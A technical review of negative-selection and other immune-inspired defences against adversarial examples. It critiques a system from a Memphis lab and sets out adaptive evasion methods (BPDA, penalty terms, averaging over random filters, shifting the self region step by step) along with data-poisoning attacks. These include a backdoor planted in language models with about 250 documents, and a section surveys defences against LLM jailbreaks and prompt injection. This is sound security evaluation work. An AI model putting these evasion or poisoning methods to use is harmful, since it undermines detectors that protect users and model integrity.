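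High false positive rates are common among detectors of this kind. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), an independent comparison that did not include the Memphis system, reports a false positive rate of about 5% for feature squeezing and describes it as acceptable compared with the other detectors. At about that rate, feature squeezing caught 94% of images from four black-box attacks in one set of tests and only 23% of FGSM images in another.

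Rare attacks also make it harder for the Memphis system to learn. Everything it flags goes into the adversarial collection, which the genetic search treats as attacks. With the rates in the example, that collection would contain more than 500 clean images for every manipulated one. The search would reward filter sequences for flagging unusual clean images and learn almost nothing about attacks. The experiments did not test this, because the researchers knew which images they had attacked.

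### Follow-up work and replication

No independent replication of the Memphis results appears to have been published. The later work comes from the same laboratory and focuses on the input filters. Roy and Dasgupta (2022), in *A Robust Framework for Adaptive Selection of Filter Ensembles*, replaced the genetic search with a different optimisation method and reported preliminary experiments in which the selected filters outperformed existing defences. Roy and Dasgupta (2024), in *Defending Learning Systems Against Mean-Shift Perturbations*, extended the tests to poisoning attacks and added EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, to MNIST and CIFAR-10.

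RAILS, an immune-inspired defence from the University of Michigan, uses clonal selection instead of negative selection. For each input, it finds similar training examples in every class, makes many altered copies of them and keeps the copies that most resemble the input. The surviving copies then vote on the label. RAILS tries to classify a manipulated input correctly, whereas the Memphis system rejects it. This avoids having to handle thousands of false alarms, but RAILS has to run its search for every input and may still give a wrong label without warning the user.

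### Immune-inspired defences for language models

Since 2025, several researchers have applied ideas from the immune system to large language models and to agents, systems in which a language model uses tools such as email to carry out tasks. The main threats are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). Most of these defences learn from attacks, so they lack the main advantage of negative detectors.

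*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a system that detects jailbreaks while the model is in use, stores each one with a refusal, and trains the model on the stored pairs. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector that combines a memory of earlier cases with a simulation of how the model would respond. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) proposes layers of defence for agents, including rules, known attack signatures and a way to share "vaccines" between agents. It cites negative selection as a forerunner. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses "negative selection" to mean training agents on known injections, which is close to the opposite of generating detectors from normal data alone.

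*AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results. It addresses injections that fit the user's request but go against the user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an agent to handle requests for a report, and an outsider might then ask for it. Sending the report fits the task, but the user may not want outsiders to have it.

The system keeps a library of "antibodies", each of which describes a type of attack by what it is meant to make the agent do, how it does so and how this relates to the user's goal. The system scores a new piece of text from 0 to 1 for its similarity on each of these three points, then multiplies the average by the share of the antibody's further conditions that the text meets. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and three of four conditions met, the final score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If the text meets any of the antibody's listed exceptions,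 the final score is zero. If the final score reaches the antibody's threshold, the system responds, perhaps by removing the text or asking the user to confirm.

The library can start empty. When a user reports an attack that got through, the system adds an antibody, and when a user reports a false alarm, it narrows the antibody responsible. Weng and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks with four language models. Starting from an empty library, it scored 81.1% on a combined measure of security and usefulness, compared with 36.6% for the best existing defence.

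The cumulative share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80, or about five successful attacks in total, nearly two of them among the first five. The system learned quickly, but only after some attacks had done the damage that negative detectors are supposed to prevent. Attacks were also common in the tests, appearing in 160 of the 200 cases in the benchmark that Weng and colleagues created, so it is hard to tell from the results how often the system would interrupt a user who is rarely attacked.

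### Recent uses of negative selection

Researchers still use negative selection, but mostly for other purposes. *Quantum Genetic Optimization for Negative Selection Algorithms in Anomaly Detection* (2026) is about where to place real-valued detectors for general anomaly detection. *An evaluation of an artificial immune system based approach to anomaly detection* (2026) returns to the original problem of finding changes in computer programs and adds a second type of receptor to the detectors. No one appears to have published a test of negative detectors, generated from clean data alone, against prompt injection or other attacks on agents.

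The most similar recent work is *Immuno-VLM* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text. It aims to recognise images that belong to none of the known classes. It uses CLIP, which represents images and descriptions as points in the same space of 512 or 768 dimensions, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

The paper argues that random negative detectors are inefficient in such a space, for much the same reason that V-detector struggles in many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.044 when d is 512. A random detector therefore lies at nearly a right angle to every class and far from the boundary where it would be useful.

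In the proposed solution, a language model writes descriptions of things that someone might confuse with each class. For dogs, these might include wolves and foxes. A filter then removes descriptions that are too close to the class, such as synonyms for "dog", and those too far from it to be useful. Removing the ones that are too close is a form of negative selection, since it discards candidates that match self, but here the candidates come from a language model's knowledge of the world instead of a random number generator.

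This could also help against manipulated images. If an attacker altered a photograph of a wolf so that a separate classifier labelled it "dog", the image might still lie near the description of a wolf in CLIP's space, and the system could detect the mismatch. Like the Memphis output filter, the system would check content, but its detectors would be placed where confusion is likely. It would fail if the alteration also moved the image towards "dog" in CLIP's space.

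## Attackers who know about the detectors

The published scores for the Memphis system come from attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the filters can instead search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the filters. The third premise is that this search fails or takes too much effort.

### The case for a moving target

Dasgupta and Gupta describe an adaptive attacker who submits a clean image, then adds noise and resubmits it until the predicted class changes. The attacker learns where the boundary between two classes lies, but nothing about the detectors, whose boundary does not depend on the classifier. The system chooses its filters and outlier detectors at random, so an attacker has to prepare for all of them. Once the system regenerates its negative detectors, a boundary that an attacker has worked out may be out of date.

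A further check uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect attackers who send many queries. The test measures the largest gap D between the cumulative distribution of the last n inputs and that of all inputs so far. With Dasgupta and Gupta's threshold, the recent inputs are suspicious if D > 1.22/√n. (They print the inequality the other way round, probably by mistake.) With n = 100, the threshold is 0.122. An attacker who sends a share p of the recent inputs can shift their distribution by at most p, so five attack queries per hundred inputs would usually go unnoticed. An attacker who has a copy of the system can experiment on the copy without sending any queries to the original.

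These measures should help against an attacker who knows only the classifier. But an adaptive attacker also knows the defence, and an attacker who searches only for the class boundary doesn't use that knowledge.

### The BPDA attempt

Most strong attacks follow gradients, and some filters have no useful gradient. Suppose a filter sets every pixel with brightness below 0.5 to 0 and all others to 1. A small change to a pixel at 0.45 leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide whether to brighten or darken the pixel.

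*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get round this. The attacker computes the filter's real output but uses the slope of a similar, smooth function to choose the next step. Here the attacker could treat the output as equal to the input, which gives a slope of 1. If a brighter output would help, the attacker raises the pixel's value, and the real output jumps to 1 once that value passes 0.5. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

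Dasgupta and Gupta list BPDA among the attacks they used for testing, but later report that they tried and failed to formulate a BPDA attack against their defence. They then call an adaptive attack on the defence impossible. They give no objective function, number of steps or success rate for the attempt, so it does not measure how well the defence resists attack.

The system actually leaves an attacker plenty of gradients to work with. The classifier receives the unfiltered image, so its own gradient is intact. The range checks on noise are yes-or-no decisions, but an attacker can replace them with a penalty:

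P(x) = Σⱼ [max(0, mⱼ(x) − uⱼ) + max(0, lⱼ − mⱼ(x))]

Here mⱼ is the jth noise measurement, and lⱼ and uⱼ are the limits of its clean range. The penalty is zero when the image passes every check, and otherwise reflects how far its measurements fall outside their ranges. Many of the filters, such as Gaussian blur, are weighted averages with ordinary gradients. An attacker would need BPDA only for filters with hard thresholds, such as Canny edge detection.

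It is not clear why the attempt failed. A failed attack by a defence's own designers is weak evidence that the defence is secure, because they may have chosen the wrong attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations, and circumvented all of them. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

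A designer's failed attempt to break a new defence may be only weak evidence that the defence is secure. As a hypothetical example, suppose that nine in ten new defences are breakable, and that designers who test a breakable one find the weakness half the time. After a failed attempt, the probability that the defence is breakable falls only from 90% to 82%.

Dasgupta and Gupta, whose own system is a dynamic defence, cite this work as evidence that some dynamic defences that supposedly resisted adaptive attacks had failed against gradient-based attacks.

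### Why evaluators assume that the design is known

Dasgupta and Gupta say that attackers cannot perceive the defences in their approach. But the paper, the thesis and the patent application describe the system in detail, and anyone who sells, installs or maintains it would know how it works. An attacker can also learn about the system by observing which inputs it rejects.

Evaluators usually assume that the attacker knows the design. Cryptographers follow the same rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, and keep only the key secret. An organisation can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design may take months. In the Memphis system, the random draws serve as the key.

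Assuming that attackers know everything about the detector can be too pessimistic. In *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Rojas (2025) accepts that attackers with partial knowledge may be more realistic. But he follows the common practice of testing the two extremes, an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and one who knows everything. A defence that withstands the fully informed attacker should also withstand those who know less. A defence that fails this test may still be useful, but its security then depends on how much attackers find out.

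### Forty filter sequences

Gupta wants the genetic search to produce at least 40 good filter sequences. An attacker would then have a 1 in 40 chance of guessing the right one. Gupta concludes from this that a successful adaptive attack would be computationally impossible.

But a chance of 1 in 40 is quite good for someone who can try again. Suppose an image passes only one of the 40 sequences, and the system makes a new draw for each submission. The probability that the image gets through at least once in n attempts is

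1 − (39/40)ⁿ

This reaches 50% after 28 attempts and 95% after 119. The attacker does not need to change the image between attempts.

There may be more than 40 combinations. Gupta also describes a version that draws one sequence from each of three pools. If the 40 sequences were split about evenly and an image had to pass all three draws, there would be about 2,400 combinations, and the attacker would need about 1,600 attempts for an even chance of success. Choosing the outlier detector at random would further increase the number of combinations.

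This calculation assumes that evading one combination doesn't help an attacker evade another, but the sequences have a lot in common. Gupta lists twelve of them, and filter 11, an edge detector, appears in seven, including five of the six best. The twelve sequences have only six different F1 scores. Five share the score 0.97880597, although one of those five uses two filters and two use six. The identical scores make it plausible that these sequences miss the same images, but don't prove it.

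Gupta writes that an attacker with white-box access could guess the most common filters and use BPDA to bypass them. In his remedy, the search saves a group of good sequences, removes their most common filters from the remaining candidates and continues, so later groups have to use different filters.

The sequences become more varied, but they all still come from the same 17 filters, and their order affects only speed. An image that stays within the clean ranges for all 17 filters therefore passes all 970 trillion possible sequences, so the attacker does not have to guess which sequence is in use.

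With four measurements per filter, the attacker has 68 conditions to meet. For small changes to an MNIST image, keeping 68 smooth measurements constant rules out at most 68 of the 784 independent directions in which the image can move. At least 716 remain, and for a CIFAR-10 image at least 3,004 of 3,072 remain. This leaves the attacker many directions to search, but they still have to find a change that fools the classifier within the budget. Only an experiment could show how often that is possible.

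If passing every filter proves too hard, the attacker can aim to pass as many random draws as possible. Let L(x) be a quantity that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, and let Pₖ(x) be the penalty under the kth of K possible draws. The attacker then minimises

L(x) + λ · (1/K) · Σₖ Pₖ(x)

where λ sets how much weight the filters get. At each step, the attacker samples a few draws, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging against randomised defences.

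Averaging works because a filter that appears in many sequences contributes to many of the penalties, so the attack optimises against it early. An image computed against one sequence may pass only 1 of the 40. If averaging produces an image that passes 12, it gets through 30% of the time, and the chance of getting through at least once in two attempts is 51%.

Random selection also means that the system will sometimes use a weak sequence. Half of the twelve sequences that Gupta lists have F1 scores below 0.8, and an attacker who keeps resubmitting an image needs the system to select a weak one only once. Gupta intends to keep only sequences above a certain accuracy, which would reduce this problem.

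### Regenerated detectors have the same blind spot

The negative detectors are random too, but none can flag an image whose features lie within the self radius of a clean sample of the predicted class. An attacker who wants the label c therefore needs to know only the features, the self radius and some clean samples of class c, not where the detectors are. The attacker can add the distance to the nearest known sample to the objective and reduce that distance with ordinary gradients, since Gupta extracts the features with a neural network. This part of the attack does not need BPDA.

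In the earlier two-dimensional example, the system flagged an input at (0.60, 0.40), which is 0.283 from the nearest self sample. If the attacker moves it 0.19 towards that sample, to about (0.47, 0.27), it will be 0.093 from the sample, inside the self radius of 0.1. No set of detectors generated from these data can then flag it.

Gupta argues that BPDA will not work on the negative detectors because their positions and radii change after each accepted input. They do change, but at a fixed self radius new clean samples can only enlarge the blind spot, so a point in it remains safe for the attacker until someone deletes samples or reduces the radius. Regenerating the detectors can hinder only attackers who rely on the gaps between them.

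The attack can still fail if turning a handwritten 3 into something close to a clean 0 takes a larger change than the budget allows. This obstacle would come from the distance between the classes in the chosen features, not from randomness or regeneration. The Memphis experiments did not measure how often an attacker could overcome it.

### How earlier detectors failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran the first large test of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacking ten detection schemes from seven recent papers under the same conditions. Many of the schemes failed to detect adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know about the detector, and all ten failed when the attacker knew about it and chose an objective function to suit it.

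None of the ten detectors used negative selection. The closest was probably a scheme by Feinman and colleagues which, like the Memphis output filter, compared an input with clean data from one class. It estimated how densely clean examples of the predicted class surround the input in the network's feature space.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties researchers had believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. This is a problem for the Memphis input filters, which assume that manipulated images have distinctive noise. The known attacks leave such noise because their objectives don't penalize it, and an attacker can add a penalty.

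Carlini and Wagner also defeated MagNet, which resembles the Memphis system in two ways. Its designers, Meng and Chen, trained its autoencoders on clean data alone, and proposed choosing among several at random so that an attacker would not know which one was in use. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders and computed images that fooled them. The same images also fooled MagNet's autoencoders, which they had not seen. They needed to know how Meng and Chen had made the autoencoders, but not which one was in use.

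Attacks on detectors have since become more efficient. The attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and a step that helps to fool the classifier may make the image easier to detect. If the attacker simply adds the two objectives, one may dominate. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues proposed a solution, Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent, which removes from each step towards one goal the part that would undo progress on the other.

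For example, suppose the attacker wants to move in the direction g = (1, 0) to fool the classifier and in the direction h = (−0.6, 0.8) to avoid detection. Since h has length 1, the adjusted step towards fooling the classifier is

g − (g · h)h = (1, 0) + 0.6 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

This step still makes progress in the direction g and is at a right angle to h, so for a small move the detector's score stays the same. Bryniarski and colleagues used the method on four detectors and reduced the classifiers' accuracy to zero without the detectors flagging any of the images.

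None of their four detectors used negative selection, and neither did any of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on V-detector or a similar algorithm, so there is no direct evidence that such attacks succeed. But adaptive attacks have defeated other detectors, so it would be unwise to assume that they would fail against these algorithms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the published defences it tested, which were designed to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections.

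### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Theory also gives a reason to doubt strong claims about detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier.

Take a system that either labels an input or rejects it. Call it robust at distance ε for a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. From this system, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything:

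1. Take the input z, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system does not reject.
3. Return the system's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so if the system accepts it, the label is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2.

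This classifier is impractical because step 2 requires searching an enormous number of images. Tramèr intends the result as a check on whether a detector's claimed robustness is believable. Classifiers that resist attacks on photographs have proved very difficult to build, and a truly robust detector would show that they can exist and need no more training data than the detector did. He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best known.

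For the Memphis system, the check matters more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If the system were robust at 8/255 for 90% of CIFAR-10 images, there would be a classifier that labels at least 90% of them correctly under any attack within 4/255. On MNIST, robustness at 0.3 implies only that there is a classifier robust at 0.15, and adversarial training already produces classifiers that withstand most known attacks at 0.3. Good detection on digits is therefore quite believable, but it is weak evidence of good detection on photographs.

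The robust classifier is easy to run, at least when each class has its own detectors and they measure Euclidean distances between images directly. Suppose a clean image x of class y lies within r_s of a clean sample of y, so the detectors for y accept it. Suppose also that, whenever an attacker moves x by up to ε and the model gives some other label c, the detectors for c flag the result. The attacker could move x straight towards the nearest sample of c, so that sample must be more than r_s + ε away from x.

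A nearest-neighbour rule that gives each image the label of its nearest clean sample, without using the model, labels x correctly after an attack of size ε/2. The attacked x is at most r_s + ε/2 from a sample of its own class and still more than r_s + ε/2 from every sample of any other class.

So if such detectors could protect most images whatever the model did, users would not need the model. By the same argument, the share of images the detectors can protect in this way is at most the share that a nearest-neighbour classifier labels correctly when nobody is attacking. Measuring that share takes minutes and requires only clean data. This short argument fails in a space of learned features, where a small change to the image may cause a large change in distance, but Tramèr's general argument still holds.

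### A recent test of detectors trained on clean data

Rojas provides the most relevant recent evidence, although his detector does not use negative selection. Ten student networks learn to reproduce the features of a larger image classifier, the teacher, on clean images. The students were not trained on manipulated images, so they should reproduce the teacher's features poorly on them. The anomaly score combines the students' average error with the disagreement among them.

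The students trained only on clean data, but Rojas used images attacked with FGSM to choose among versions of them. He considers this step useful but not necessary.

He first tested the detector against attackers who did not know about it. The table shows results for PGD with a budget of 8/255. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.20 and random guessing scores 0.02. The last column comes from a separate test with a budget of 0.1, and shows how often an attacker with full knowledge fooled the classifier and the detector at once.

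| Data | Detection score, unaware attacker | Classifier accuracy under that attack | Success of fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.200 | 99% | The attack failed |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.185 | 3% | About 20% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.087 | 0.4% | Very high |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.023 | 0% | Very high |

On ImageNet, Rojas's detector was hardly better than guessing even when the attacker ignored it. The rival Mahalanobis detector scored 0.154 there, helped by training on FGSM examples, but the informed attacker defeated it too. On SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.157, not far below Rojas's detector, yet the informed attack succeeded against it almost every time. A detector's good score against unaware attackers is therefore a poor guide to its performance against informed ones.

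The SVHN result is encouraging because it shows that a detector trained on clean data can make an informed attack much harder. Rojas suggests that rival detectors use only the classifier's features, which an attacker can keep close to normal, whereas his student networks also respond to changes in the image itself. He claims in his abstract that his detector was the only one to remain robust on two of the four data sets, SVHN and MNIST. This is true of SVHN, but on MNIST the attack failed against every detector.

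The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks, because the attack's budget of 0.1 (about 26/255) is a third of the usual 0.3. In Rojas's figures, PGD with no detector to avoid left the classifier with an accuracy of 96% at 16/255 and 22% at 32/255, so some of the resistance at 0.1 probably came from the classifier rather than the detectors.

The attack could also have been stronger. It combined the two goals in a weighted sum, and Rojas tried 12 weights with 20 steps each and no random restarts. He argues that more steps would be impractical because testing all the weights on one image already took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card. That is a serious limit for a researcher testing thousands of images, but much less serious for an attacker who needs only one, since 1,000 steps for each weight would take about 83 minutes at the same speed.

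The 20% success rate on SVHN also depends on a threshold that rejects one clean image in ten. With a lower false alarm rate, the attack would probably succeed more often. The attack's formula, as printed in the thesis, has inconsistent signs, and minimising it as written would make the image easier to detect. The high success rates elsewhere suggest that the program was correct, but anyone repeating the test would have to check this.

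### What a convincing test would contain

A test of negative detectors should begin with a complete specification of the defence, including the features, the clean samples, the self radius, the target coverage and the rules for regenerating detectors. Dasgupta and Gupta leave out several of these. The designers should publish their code and invite other researchers to attack it. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. If the designers change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack.

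The evaluators would then measure the false alarm rate on new clean images and keep all thresholds fixed. The attacker would know everything except the random draws and would use the standard budgets. Each part of the defence needs an attack designed for it.

| Part of the defence | Attack that would test it |
|---|---|
| Noise ranges | A gradient attack with a penalty for leaving the ranges, using BPDA for filters with hard thresholds |
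| Random choice of filters and outlier detectors | The same attack, averaged over many draws |
| Negative detectors | An attack that moves the image's features to within the self radius of the wrong class |
| Secret parameters | An attack computed on a copy that the attacker has trained |
| Monitoring of queries | HopSkipJump, counting every rejection as a failed attempt and mixing the queries with normal traffic |

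The evaluators should combine these attacks image by image. If one attack defeats the defence on half of the images and another defeats it on the other half, reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting results for the best attack on each image.

Evaluators of a randomised defence also have to submit each image many times. If an image gets through with probability q on each independent attempt, it gets through at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A defence that stops an image 98% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of letting it through at least once in 100 attempts. Limiting attempts per user would help, as long as attackers cannot easily open new accounts.

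If the attacks fail, the evaluators need to check whether the defence is strong or the attacks are weak. Adding more steps and random restarts should not change the result much. The success rate should also rise with the budget and approach 100% when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker could then replace the 3 with a clean 0. If it does not, the attack is probably flawed.

Finally, the evaluators should run the same attacks on the input filters alone and on a nearest-neighbour rule with the same features and self radius. They could test the nearest-neighbour rule first, because every attack that gets past it also gets past V-detector. If attacks get past the rule on half of the images, no set of detectors can stop them on those images, even if the detectors are chosen at random or regenerated often.

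## Manipulated training data and detectors that keep learning

The attacks in the previous section do not alter the detectors' normal data. The fourth premise, that this data is clean, matters for two tasks. An organisation may want to use detectors to screen a training set for poisoned examples before it trains a model. It also has to protect the normal data used to build the detectors, which is harder if the system keeps adding new inputs to that data.

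Dasgupta and Gupta claim that their input filters can detect and deter poisoning, and that negative filtering will stop a "Trojan AI", a model that someone has tampered with, from changing decisions. Their experiments test neither claim. They describe their threat model as a set of evasion attacks, and the threat model in Gupta's thesis also lists only attacks that alter the inputs to a finished model. Roy and Dasgupta's 2022 follow-up discusses reducing the impact of data poisoning, although its title refers to detecting adversarial inputs. Their 2024 paper tested poisoning, but on input filters rather than negative detectors.

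### Screening a training set

Detectors generated from a training set cannot screen that same set, because they match nothing in it, including any poisoned examples. They need to be generated from a separate sample that somebody has checked.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested a defence of this kind on linear classifiers. It works as follows:

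1. People check a sample of the data and split it by class.
2. A program scores how unusual each trusted item is within its class, for example by its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted item.
3. The program sets a threshold for each class so that a chosen share of the trusted items, such as 99%, score below it.
4. It scores each new training item against the class on its label and discards the item if the score is above the threshold.

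The attacker in these experiments knows the training data and the learning method. The attack starts with real items that have the wrong label and moves them step by step in the direction that most increases the trained model's error. A mislabelled point can shift a linear classifier's boundary more when it lies further from that boundary, so the attack tends to move poisoned points away from the genuine data. In a two-dimensional illustration with 25 samples per class, a single poisoned point shifted the boundary considerably, but the point ended up at the edge of the permitted region.

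Such points are easy to detect. The table shows the classifier's error on Spambase, a collection of emails, with thresholds at 99%. The poisoned share is the number of poisoned emails divided by the 200 clean training emails.

| Poisoned share | No screening | Fifth-nearest neighbour | One-class SVM | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
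| 10% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 11.1% |

With the fifth-neighbour score, the error was the same at every poisoned share, so the screen probably removed all the poison. The attack was more damaging on MNIST images of 1s and 7s, where a poisoned share of 20% raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. Fifth-neighbour screening with a 90% threshold reduced it to 7.9%. Without any poison, the same screening raised the error from 3.7% to 4.4%.

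None of these screens uses negative detectors, but the fifth-neighbour score is closely related to the nearest-neighbour rule that V-detector would reproduce with complete coverage. Negative detectors might therefore do about as well against this attack.

The practical benefit is less clear. Paudice and colleagues propose checking a small fraction of the data, but their trusted samples were as large as their training sets, at 200 emails or 800 images each. A user with 200 trusted emails could train the classifier on them alone and expect an error of about 11.2%, and few of the screening results were better. Screening is worthwhile when the untrusted data greatly outnumber the trusted data, but these experiments do not show how well screening 20,000 emails with 200 trusted ones would work.

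### Poisons that look normal

Some poisoned training items are not outliers. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker leaves a real item unchanged but gives it the wrong label. Paudice and colleagues found that, without screening, label flipping did less harm than the optimised attack. However, it was much harder to detect, and they concluded that their defence could not mitigate it effectively. A spam email with few telltale words may resemble legitimate emails more than some legitimate emails resemble one another. If an attacker labels it as legitimate, it falls inside the self region for that class.

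An attacker can also design poisoned data to pass the screen. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) considers an attacker who can add poisoned items equal to 3% of the clean data, or 300 items for a clean set of 10,000. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the defence. The defender fits an anomaly detector to the combined data, discards the most unusual items in each class (the top 5%, for example) and trains a classifier on the rest.

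"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" considers five detectors. They measure a training item's distance from the centre of its class, its position along the line between the two class centres, the model's training error on it, its distance from a lower-dimensional space fitted to the data, and its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Earlier poisoning attacks failed against these defences. The paper's new attacks evaded them and raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of emails for spam detection, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews.

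An attacker can evade a detector that measures the distance to each point's fifth-nearest neighbour by putting many poisoned items in the same place. If a point has five exact copies, that distance is zero. Koh and colleagues show that an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points against a two-class support vector machine. An attacker who can add 300 points could therefore add 150 copies of each, and the detector would rate them as the most normal items in the set.

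Detectors based on class centres are harder to fool with clusters. To get past them, the attacker searches for the most harmful points that stay within the detector's limits. A direct search is slow because every change to the poison requires retraining the model. One of the attacks avoids this by first choosing a model with a high error on the test data but a low error on the training data. It then looks for permitted points that would make the learning method produce that model. As a result, the poisoned items need not have a high training error, so discarding the items that the model fits worst does not reliably remove them.

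A trusted sample would defeat the clustering trick, because only trusted items, not copies of a poisoned item, would count as neighbours. It would probably help much less against the constrained search. In a balanced data set, a 3% budget used entirely on one class makes up less than 6% of that class. The poison therefore moves the class centre by less than 6% of the poison's distance from it, so a detector fitted to trusted data would have had almost the same limits.

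Negative detectors generated from trusted data impose the same kind of constraint. The attacker has to keep each poisoned item within the self radius of a trusted item with the same label, or find a gap between detectors. The harm an attacker can do within that limit depends on the radius and the model, and would have to be measured for each system.

The poisoned share can also be far smaller than 3%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in each, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

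In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 poisoned documents are one in 400,000. A screen that discards the most unusual 1% would remove a million documents to catch at most 250 of them. It would also have to catch nearly all of the poisoned documents, because if it caught 90%, an attacker could submit 2,500 and still have 250 left.

In the main experiments, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The poisoned documents also contained gibberish, which an outlier detector might well notice, so the result does not show that the poison would get past screening. A backdoor that makes a model write ordinary-looking text would be harder for such a detector to find.

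### Poison in the detectors' own data

Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs to a training set, each with a small yellow patch and the label "speed limit". Negative detectors could catch the resulting backdoor when the model is in use, because a stop sign does not look like a speed limit sign. Dasgupta and Gupta presumably mean this when they say that negative filtering will stop a Trojan AI.

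But if the user generates the "speed limit" detectors from the same training set, the patched stop signs are part of self. Even one patched sign creates a blind spot around it the size of the self radius. So the claim can only hold if the detectors have a cleaner source of normal data than the model does. Paudice and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker can poison the outlier detector in their own defence if the data behind it are not trustworthy.

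A system that starts without data faces this problem from the start. Gupta's clean collection begins empty, so the user has to supply clean samples or assume that the first inputs are clean. He found that a one-class SVM and an isolation forest needed about 250 samples per class on MNIST, or 2,500 for all ten digits.

After that, every attack the system misses joins the clean collection. In the earlier example of a service with a million inputs a day, the detectors miss five manipulated inputs each day. These would add about 1,800 self samples in a year, even if no attacker tried to corrupt the collection.

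### Moving the boundary one input at a time

The Memphis system adds accepted inputs to self each time it regenerates its detectors. This lets it follow gradual changes in normal data, but it also lets an attacker extend the self region.

In an idealised case, the nearest self sample lies at 0 on a line, the self radius is 0.1, and the detectors cover everything outside it. An attacker who wants the system to accept an input at 0.7 first submits one at 0.1, which the system accepts because it lies just within the self radius. After the next regeneration, this input is a self sample, so the system accepts anything up to 0.2. The attacker then submits inputs at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, waiting for a regeneration each time. After six accepted inputs and six regenerations, the system accepts the input at 0.7.

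For a target at distance D and a self radius r_s, the number of accepted inputs needed is

k = ⌈D / r_s⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. The number of clean samples does not appear in the formula, so a collection of a million clean images offers no more protection than a collection of ten if the nearest one is equally far from the target. On Gupta's schedule of one regeneration per 100 clean inputs, an attacker would need to supply only one accepted input in every hundred, six times in a row.

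A real attack would be harder in some ways, because each intermediate input has to be an actual image that has the right features, passes the noise check, and gets the right label from the classifier. An attacker who wants the system to accept a 3 as a "0" needs images part of the way between the two digits that the classifier still labels "0". Evasion attacks can produce such labels, but nobody has shown how often the images would also have the right features and pass the noise check.

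In many dimensions, however, fewer steps may be enough, because the self radius has to be large compared with the distance between classes. In the experiment with two concentric spheres, the self radius had to be at least 1.25, while points on different spheres were typically only 1.64 apart. At that radius, accepting one point halfway between two such points would bring the other class inside the self region.

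A detector based on an average is much more resistant. Suppose it accepts anything within 0.1 of the mean of all its data. A new point at the edge of the accepted region moves the mean of n points by only 0.1/(n + 1), and the effect shrinks as the data accumulate. After k such points, the mean has moved by about

0.1 · ln(1 + k/n)

To bring the target at 0.7 within range, the mean has to move by 0.6, which takes about 402 attack points for every original clean point. Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed attacks on this type of detector in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. The protection depends on keeping the old data. If the detector stores a fixed number of points and drops one for each one it adds, the mean keeps moving at a steady rate instead of slowing down.

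The table compares how many accepted attack points are needed in the idealised case. The figures for mean-based detectors assume 1,000 clean points at the start and no clean inputs during the attack.

| Rule for accepting an input | Attack points needed |
|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the nearest self sample, as for V-detector with complete coverage | 6 |
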